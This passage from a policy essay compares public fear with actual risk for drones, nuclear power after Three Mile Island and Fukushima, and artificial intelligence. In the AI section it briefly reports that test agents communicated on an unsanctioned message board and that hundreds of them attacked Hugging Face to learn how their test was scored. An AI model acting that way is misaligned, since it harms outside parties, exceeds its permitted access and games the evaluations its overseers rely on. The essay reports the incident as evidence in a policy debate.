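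A thermal camera on a drone is like a bayonet mount on a rifle in that soldiers use both and neither is much evidence that the owner is dangerous. But a thermal camera changes what a drone can do, which is why rescue teams want one. The FCC's list is therefore less cosmetic than the 1994 list of assault weapon features, and it would take away more that is useful. It is also broader, since one feature would be enough for a drone to be covered. Timm's other complaint is that Congress at least voted on assault weapons, while an agency is deciding about drones, and this is hard to answer.

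## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Nuclear accidents outside the Soviet Union have killed few members of the public, but governments regulate nuclear power more strictly than almost any other industry, and Germany decided to close all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Guns, by contrast, kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, yet most gun owners do not have to register them. Nuclear power is also a rare case in which economists have tried to count the deaths that a precaution caused.

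### How lay people and experts ranked nuclear power

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Three groups consisted of ordinary people: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club, a business and community-service club. The fourth consisted of 15 professional risk assessors. The researchers urged people to check their numbers against one another until they believed they were right. In this selection, 1 is the riskiest of the 30 and 30 the safest:

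| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The lay groups ranked cars and handguns much as the experts did, so they had some ability to judge risk. They disagreed most sharply with the experts about nuclear power, and also with each other, since the Active Club ranked it only eighth.

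The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest activity on the list, even though they thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than any other. They disagreed with the experts because they were thinking of a year with a major accident, not because they did not know how few people reactors usually killed.

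Ranking risks by expected deaths can be rational. If a reactor accident would kill 50,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 50 deaths a year, even if nobody has died yet. The calculation depends on the probability, and a few decades of reactor operation provided little evidence about it.

Other features of nuclear power add to the dread. People living near a reactor did not choose the risk, cannot see radiation and may not learn for decades whether it harmed them. An X-ray patient also receives radiation, but agrees to it and expects to benefit. Many people also associate reactors with nuclear weapons. The survey took place before any serious accident at an American commercial plant, so Three Mile Island did not create the fear.

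### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes left a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania without enough cooling water, and part of its core melted. It was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. About two million people lived nearby, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that they received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation above the natural background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest dose anyone off the site could have received was below 100 millirem, about what the area's natural radiation gives in a year.

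Federal scientists projected that the Three Mile Island accident would cause less than one fatal cancer, and most later studies of nearby residents have found no lasting effect on health. Steven Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, disagreed after re-examining cancer rates near the plant, but most researchers accept the official conclusion.

The public had good reason to be frightened in the first days, when the engineers themselves did not know what was happening inside the reactor. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier, which made the fear worse, and the newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers that the horror "could get much worse". President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, reportedly told his staff that the accident was minor but would not say so in public because he feared the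 anti-nuclear wing of his party. The evidence for this is only anecdotal, but if it is true, Carter behaved like the officials in Kuran and Sunstein's model who hide their doubts to protect their reputations.

Slovic interpreted the public's alarm more respectfully. A train crash that kills many people may cause little concern beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood system can be a warning that its operators do not understand it either, and that worse accidents will follow. On this view, people were reacting less to the 1 millirem of radiation than to learning that a meltdown was possible, after the industry had assured them it was not.

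The government tightened the rules considerably. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists changes to emergency planning, operator training, radiation protection and human factors engineering (designing control rooms so that people make fewer mistakes). Operators' mistakes had helped cause the accident, so these changes addressed a real weakness. American reactors ran at about 60 per cent of their capacity until 1985 and reached about 90 per cent by 2000. Better training and oversight may have contributed to this increase, though the industry was also gaining experience.

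### Did the accident end American reactor building?

No company got a permit to build a new American reactor for about three decades after 1979. The order of events makes it doubtful that Three Mile Island, or the rules that followed it, killed the industry, as many people conclude.

US electricity companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They placed the last order in 1978, and later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

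*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) had earlier set out the economic reasons. In the 1960s, demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to about 3 per cent, which takes 23 years to double demand. Companies had ordered power stations for the faster rate. They normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more.

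Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent around 1980. A company that borrows $1 billion for a half-built reactor owes $1.26 billion after three years at 8 per cent interest, but $1.73 billion at 20 per cent, before it has sold any electricity from the reactor. Companies had also begun building some reactors with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, so they had to make expensive changes during construction. In France, Germany and Britain, costs rose without any comparable accident.

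Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue the opposite, noting that companies abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. This is a good objection, because abandoning a half-built reactor wastes far more money than cancelling an order. They also compared the United States with a combination of other countries, weighted to match its reactor building before 1979. From the gap that opened afterwards, they estimate that the United States would have had about 200 more reactors without the accident, and that replacing coal and gas with them would have prevented about 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution by 2020.

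The estimate of lives lost is hard to believe. The method attributes to the accident the effects of anything that influenced the United States more than the other countries after 1979, including a 1978 law that opened the electricity market to independent producers. Poberejsky and Gex also assume that, without the accident, new inventions would have made reactors about three times as powerful. The largest reactors in the 1970s produced nearly 1.5 gigawatts, and no country has since built one that produces 2, including countries that kept building reactors.

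Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed reactors already under construction. Some of the 32 abandoned reactors might therefore have been completed without the accident, but interest rates peaked in the same years, so nobody can say how many. The accident did not cause the collapse in new orders, which had already happened.

### Fukushima and the Japanese shutdown

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people in north-eastern Japan. Waves of up to 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had a 5.7-metre sea wall and emergency generators in unsealed basements. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down and released radioactive material.

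Radiation from the Fukushima accident has killed very few people, if any. Japan's government has accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as work-related, and one projection puts the eventual number of cancer deaths at about 130. The responses to the accident killed many more people.

Around 156,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident, some on official orders and some by choice. More than 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during the evacuation or soon after it, some after long journeys without proper care. Others, mostly old people, died over the following months and years from the stress of moving and disrupted medical treatment. An early count of deaths attributed to the evacuation was 1,232, and the official figure for Fukushima prefecture has since passed 2,300, though it includes some people displaced by the tsunami.

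Even the lower figure is about 1 death for every 130 people who left. Radiation specialists commonly assume that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the evacuation would have had to spare the average person about 160 millisieverts (16,000 millirem). The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated that the evacuation spared adults at most 50 millisieverts.

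The first evacuation order was not necessarily a mistake, because reactor buildings were exploding and nobody knew how much radiation would escape or where the wind would carry it. As with the airport closures, the early decision is easier to defend than what followed. Healthy adults could leave and return within weeks at little risk, but the authorities could have kept frail patients indoors until they had proper transport, and let people return to the less contaminated areas much sooner.

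Japan also stopped its nuclear power stations. Reactors there must close regularly for inspection, and after the accident they stayed closed while the government rewrote the safety rules. Within 14 months all of them were idle. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 per cent of the country's electricity. Companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

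The precautionary principle holds that a government should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how the higher electricity prices affected health. It compared regions, since prices rose more in those that had relied more on nuclear power. It found that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more died in very cold weather. Across 21 large cities, the paper attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the price rises.

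They conclude that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The figures for the 21 cities alone don't quite support this, because the evacuation deaths and projected cancers add up to about 1,360, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from price rises in those cities. But the cities hold only 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the price rises killed about 4,600 people, far more than the accident did, even using the later count of evacuation deaths.

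The deaths came from cold homes, and the government could have prevented many of them by subsidising heating for old and poor people while the reactors were closed. This weakens the case against the shutdown, though not against the way Japan carried it out. The price of imported gas was also high in those years, so a shutdown at another time might have killed fewer people.

### The German exit

Germany's government had recently extended the lives of its reactors when the Fukushima accident happened. It withdrew the extensions three days later, and within three months it had committed to closing every reactor by 2022. Chancellor Angela Merkel's party faced a difficult election in Baden-Württemberg that March and lost to a coalition led by the Greens.

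Fear after Fukushima clearly set the date of Germany's nuclear phase-out, but the policy was older. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, after decades of protest. The accident led Merkel to restore and accelerate the plan, which she had just relaxed, much as Love Canal gave momentum to a law that the EPA was already drafting.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what replaced the lost electricity. They trained a computer model on hourly power plant records to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices and the weather. They then used it to estimate what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running, and took the difference from actual output as the effect of the closures. Most of the replacement came from coal and imports.

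Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) gives the figures from an early version of the study, covering the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017:

| Effect of the closures | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from extra air pollution in Germany | 1,100, valued at $8.7 billion |
| Extra carbon dioxide | 36 million tonnes, valued at $1.8 billion |
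| Higher electricity costs | $1.6 billion |
| Benefit from avoided accidents and waste | Less than $200 million |

In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the total cost from about $12 billion a year to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Pollution deaths still make up most of the cost, but the figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the higher estimate, and the true number may well be several hundred. The study infers these deaths from the extra pollution and from research on how pollution affects health, so nobody can identify the victims.

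Renewable output grew quickly, and total output from coal and gas plants fell. Defenders of the exit say that wind and solar power replaced the reactors, but coal and gas output would have fallen further if the reactors had stayed open, and the study measures that difference.

A rougher calculation supports the result. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,000 years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident in about 700 years. Preventing these accidents would justify even the lowest cost, €3 billion a year, only if each one did about €2 trillion of damage. Japan's official estimate for Fukushima is roughly a tenth of that.

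### The case for caution

The German decision can be fairly defended on the grounds that the figure of 700 years rests on only two accidents, a very small sample. Safety engineers had aimed for at most one large release in 100,000 years of reactor operation, and the actual rate was about 14 times higher. The drone estimate based on bird strikes was wrong by a much larger factor, even though it used far more data. A government might therefore reasonably distrust any calculation of the chance of a nuclear disaster.

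The size of the worst accident is uncertain too. Most of the radiation from Fukushima blew out over the Pacific, which would not happen with a reactor in the middle of Germany. Still, German reactors did not face tsunamis, and the probability of an accident multiplied by its damage would have to be about ten times higher than the record suggests for the benefits of the closures to exceed their costs.

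Operators had also given the public reasons for distrust. Japan's independent investigation commission called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster" that should have been foreseen and prevented. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it did not raise the wall in time. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake's centre, had a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely, and people whose homes the tsunami had destroyed took shelter there.

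In 1981 the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California discovered that it had installed pipe supports the wrong way round, which weakened the plant's protection against earthquakes. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protesters at that plant and others with building the industry's safety culture, because they had to learn enough engineering to find each plant's faults. If so, public fear is part of the reason for reactors' good safety record.

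That is a strong argument for strict rules and independent inspectors, but a weaker one for closing reactors that already meet the rules. Waste is also a weak argument for closure, because Germany needs a permanent store for the waste it has already produced, whether or not it produces somewhat more.

Governments may also treat a disaster as worse than the same number of scattered deaths. A meltdown can empty towns for years, while pollution kills people one at a time all over the country. The Toulouse School of Economics suspects that the German government would have made the same decision even if it had seen the pollution figures, because the television pictures from Japan were so powerful. But the government never compared the two harms, since it made the decision without assessing costs and benefits.

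### Restarts and looser rules

Fear of nuclear power has weakened, or other worries have overtaken it. In Gallup's polls, 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy both shortly before Fukushima and a year after it. Support fell to its lowest point, 44 per cent, in 2016, when fuel was cheap and there had been no new accident, which suggests that accidents alone do not drive opinion. By 2025 support had recovered to 61 per cent.

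Much of the rest of nuclear power's decline had financial causes. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when it closed 15 years before its licence expired. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand were making many American reactors unprofitable, according to Physics Today. In 2024 the reactor's owner, Constellation, agreed to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years, mainly for data centres. The company planned to reopen the plant in 2027 as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

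Japan has moved more slowly. Nine reactors had restarted by 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, and 14 had done so by the end of 2025, including one at Onagawa. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first since the disaster, but had to stop it within days to investigate an alarm. In a survey by the local prefecture a few months earlier, 60 per cent of residents said the conditions for a restart were not met, and almost 70 per cent were worried about TEPCO running the plant. Public fear persisted there, but the national government wanted to import less fuel and cut carbon emissions, and the prefecture's governor and assembly agreed to the restart.

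Most Germans turned against the nuclear exit too late to prevent it. Around 2020, 81 per cent still supported it. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, the government kept the last three reactors open for a few extra months. It closed them in April 2023, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent thought the closure was wrong. A company can seldom restart a reactor once dismantling has begun, whereas an airport can reopen an hour after a false alarm.

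American rules are now loosening as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Regulators use that assumption to justify spending money on reducing doses that are already tiny. Scientists cannot easily test it at doses as low as those from Three Mile Island, because any extra cancers would be hard to detect among the hundreds of thousands that the two million people nearby would get anyway.

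## Artificial intelligence, where the most feared harm has not happened

Engineers who estimate the chance of a nuclear disaster have only two very large accidents to base their estimates on. People who estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill much of humanity, or permanently escape human control, have no past cases, and their estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. AI has already harmed people in less dramatic ways, and legislators have written rules about some of those harms and about a few that have only been forecast.

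### The harm so far

Some AI tools turn ordinary photographs of women or children into fake nudes. Several families blame chatbots for a teenager's suicide. In September 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported that criminals and foreign state-sponsored groups were using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens (Barrett, 2026, *Making Sense of AI Dread?*).

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on cybersecurity problems. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was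 scored.

A break-in at one company is far from the harm people fear most, which is AI systems acting against human interests with nobody able to stop them. But it may be a warning that deserves more attention than the damage alone would justify, as Three Mile Island was in Slovic's account.

### The charge of panic

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, published an essay in 2023 called *Why AI Will Save the World*. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen also calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. His *Availability Cascades* applies the theory to news, politics and social media and does not mention AI, but together his two positions amount to a charge that many sceptics make, that fear of AI has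 spread mainly because people keep repeating it. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics", after failed predictions of famine and overpopulation.

Andreessen gave his reasons in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, also from 2023. He argued that humans fight for dominance because evolution rewarded conflict, whereas AI has no such drive because engineers build it as a tool. He also saw a contradiction in a well-known thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make paper clips, since the machine would have to be clever enough to evade every control yet stupid enough to care only about paper clips. Above all, he complained that the people predicting doom offer no testable hypothesis. He was not impressed that some of them had helped to invent the technology, since in his view brilliant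 nuclear physicists had been terrible at predicting how nuclear technology would affect society.

Asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said it would be an AI that "starts to do incredibly devious things" that it had decided to do. The Hugging Face attack partly meets that standard. Hundreds of capable agents attacked another company to find out how a test was scored, a goal about as narrow as making paper clips. They did this without needing an evolved urge to dominate. Andreessen's other examples were an AI that builds its own chip factories and one that hires a hitman, and nothing in July came close to either.

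The best evidence for a cascade comes from September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reaction with those to earlier warnings. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. A stronger argument alone cannot explain a hundredfold increase since February. Lichtenberg thinks that anger about data centres had already made the audience receptive, and that a cascade may explain the rest of the increase.

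Some AI scares are false. On 30 November 2026, a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, the encryption that protects much of online banking. Governments issued statements, and people online told one another to fill water jugs. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, Anthropic published the research that evening, and it had not broken RSA.

The RSA scare lasted a day because a single document could settle the question, but no document can do that for a catastrophe that may lie decades ahead. The wider alarm also differs from Kuran and Sunstein's model because its doubters speak openly. They include wealthy investors and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award for the research behind modern AI. The worry is also older than the publicity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) documents that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief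 executive, was debating in 2013 whether superintelligence would destroy humanity, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. A cascade could therefore explain why the alarm was so loud in September 2026, but not where it came from. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade would not show that Coxon was wrong, either.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half put the chance at 10 per cent or higher. Alexander notes that most of them were academics with no company affiliation. A survey reported in November 2026 found that more than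 half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

These surveys show that cranks and salesmen are not the only people who take the danger seriously, but they are weaker evidence of how large it is. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer, and self-selection can matter a great deal. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. The answers are also not independent, because researchers read and talk to one another, much as the witnesses at Gatwick did. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thinks the insiders are sincere but that this is no reason to believe them, since nearly all of the AI safety community belongs to the same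 intellectual movement.

Forecasters offer a partial check. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years, on two assumptions about the technology. Slow progress meant that by 2030 AI would be no more than a capable assistant. Rapid progress meant that it would match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

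| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey also asked about a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. The public's figure was 35 per cent. The public had been more afraid of nuclear power than the experts were, but it thought this disaster less likely than they did, which makes it hard to argue that panic has pushed ordinary people's fears beyond the evidence.

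### Multiplying by eight billion

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill about 800 million people. At the median expert's estimate of a 2 per cent chance if progress is slow, the expected toll by 2100 is 16 million deaths, or about 216,000 a year. At 10 per cent it is 80 million, or more than a million a year. A rule that cut the probability by one hundredth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, that rule would be worth $800 billion.

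Even a very small chance of catastrophe can outweigh every harm AI has done so far. The philosopher Huw Price complains that well-qualified people forget this when they discuss AI. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A town that ignores any danger with an expected harm below one death a year could ignore a gas store that would kill 500 people if the annual chance of an explosion were under 1 in 500. For an event that would kill all eight billion people alive, the annual chance would have to be under 1 in 8 billion. Hardly anyone who calls the danger from AI negligible can claim to know that the chance is that low.

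But the same arithmetic can justify almost anything. If someone claims that a new video game has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths. That figure is meaningful only if there is a reason to believe the probability, and estimates of rare accidents have proved unreliable even where there was a record to work from.

Combining the experts' estimates does not solve the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01 per cent and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the same award, at 20 per cent, and warns that people define doom differently. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 20 is about 10 per cent, roughly half of Bengio's estimate, and LeCun's exact figure barely affects it. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, gives both estimates equal weight on a logarithmic scale and is about 0.45 per cent.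 The choice between these two reasonable formulas changes the expected harm by a factor of 22.

It is harder to know what a rule would do. The forecasters estimated the danger, but not how much a particular law would reduce it. If a strict law slowed careful companies and let careless ones overtake them, it might raise the probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the 80,000 lives would count against the law instead of for it.

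### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

The sceptics' idea of the cascade comes partly from Sunstein, who has also made an argument that supports their opponents. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And nobody can state the odds of some dangers, which makes them matters of uncertainty rather than risk.

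*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) shows that there are stages between known probabilities and complete uncertainty. A regulator may know only that a danger to 10 million people has a probability between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, but that range, equal to 250 to 500 expected victims, is precise enough to act on. Estimates of the probability of the most feared harm from AI run from under 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which is too wide a range to use in the same way.

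For such cases, some lawyers recommend maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI is a prime candidate for this approach. If the worst result of regulating is slower growth and the worst result of waiting is mass death, maximin favors regulating.

Maximin ignores probabilities, so it turns probability neglect into a method. Applying it also requires considering the worst that precaution could do, and Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima is a warning that precautions can kill. Strict limits on AI might delay a cure for a common disease, or leave the most powerful systems to a government with no limits at all. The principle is most convincing when the precaution places little burden on companies and can be reversed, such as making them publish their safety plans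 and report accidents. It is much less useful for deciding whether the world should stop developing AI.

### The fears that became rules

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, along with systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies must also build safeguards into other AI systems to prevent such use, as Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban followed a scandal at the start of 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people. In the United States, the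 Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish such images and ordered websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

The harm from AI nudification already happens often, its victims can be identified, and few people will defend the products that cause it. The amendment that introduced the European ban on nudification also postponed the law's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The same law sets a lower maximum, €15 million or 3 per cent, for breaches of the duties meant to prevent catastrophes from the most capable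 general models.

The rules on chatbots and children followed deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Both families sued, and Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which became law in October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. New York adopted rules on AI companions the same year.

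Two deaths can't show how common the harm is, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in any suicide. But many people do talk to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have found help in those conversations. California's requirements of a procedure and a reminder are light given that number, so a few vivid cases seem to have led the state to a modest rule about a widespread problem.

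No accident prompted the laws on the most advanced AI models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the chance of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

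Both state laws predate the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot have prompted them. California responded to the attack by suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

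### Public worry and federal law

In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts these answers with the 85 per cent of chatbot users in the same poll who found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. A person can fear AI and still use a chatbot, because one person giving it up does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. But people can answer "somewhat likely" without much conviction, and the poll does not show how much they would give up for protection.

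More than a year after that poll, Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models. By contrast, the government set up a national register of drone owners when few Americans were frightened of drones.

People have had more success against data centres. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64 per cent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing and that 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. In other polls, at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their own area, more than opposed a local nuclear plant. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, and that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict construction. Residents can see a building and an electricity bill, and a county board can refuse a data centre a permit but has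 no such power over superintelligence.

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, calls the outcome licensing in practice. Experts and superforecasters surveyed just before the order gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The order did not count as such a restriction, because the models were already on sale.

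### Incidents, forecasts and organised interests

The evidence suggests that incidents prompted the rules on fake nudes and chatbots. Those incidents had victims and campaigners, and the laws followed within about two years. The state laws on advanced models most likely came from forecasts of harm, since nothing had yet happened to justify them.

Organised interests shaped how strong those laws were. SB 1047 failed after the industry opposed it, and Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, quotes Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz describing how they spent "a tremendous amount of time" with members of Congress from both parties. The two men backed Trump in 2024, partly because they disliked the Biden administration's AI policies. Trump's government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, so lobbying doesn't always produce the expected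 result.

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies spread fear to win rules that suit them. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it, and Barrett calls the executives' apocalyptic talk misdirection. Alexander gives evidence against the claim that the fear is invented, since independent academics share it and Amodei held it before he had a company to protect. That evidence doesn't address Stoller's worry, because a sincere person can still write rules that favour his own firm. But SB 53 offers little support for that worry. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not protect large companies by burdening small competitors.

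Senators responded to Coxon's warning within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to.

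If one of these bills passes, it will be hard to say why, because its supporters will be able to cite the Hugging Face attack, the researchers' forecasts and the polls, and the companies will have lobbied over every clause.

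## Whether safety rules in general match the size of the risks

Vivid cases such as drones, mass shootings, reactor accidents and AI can't show how often rules are out of proportion to the risks, because a government might overreact to one frightening risk and treat a hundred dull ones sensibly. Since the 1980s, researchers have therefore compared many risks at once. They have found huge differences in the cost of saving a life, but some of the best-known figures come from rules that no government ever put into force.

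### The price of a year of life

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States. They included vaccinations, advice on quitting smoking, car safety, fire prevention, and limits on arsenic, asbestos and radiation. For each measure, the researchers divided the net cost by the years of life it would save. If a measure costs $1 million and saves one person who then lives another 20 years, it costs $50,000 per year of life. These were the medians:

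| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life.

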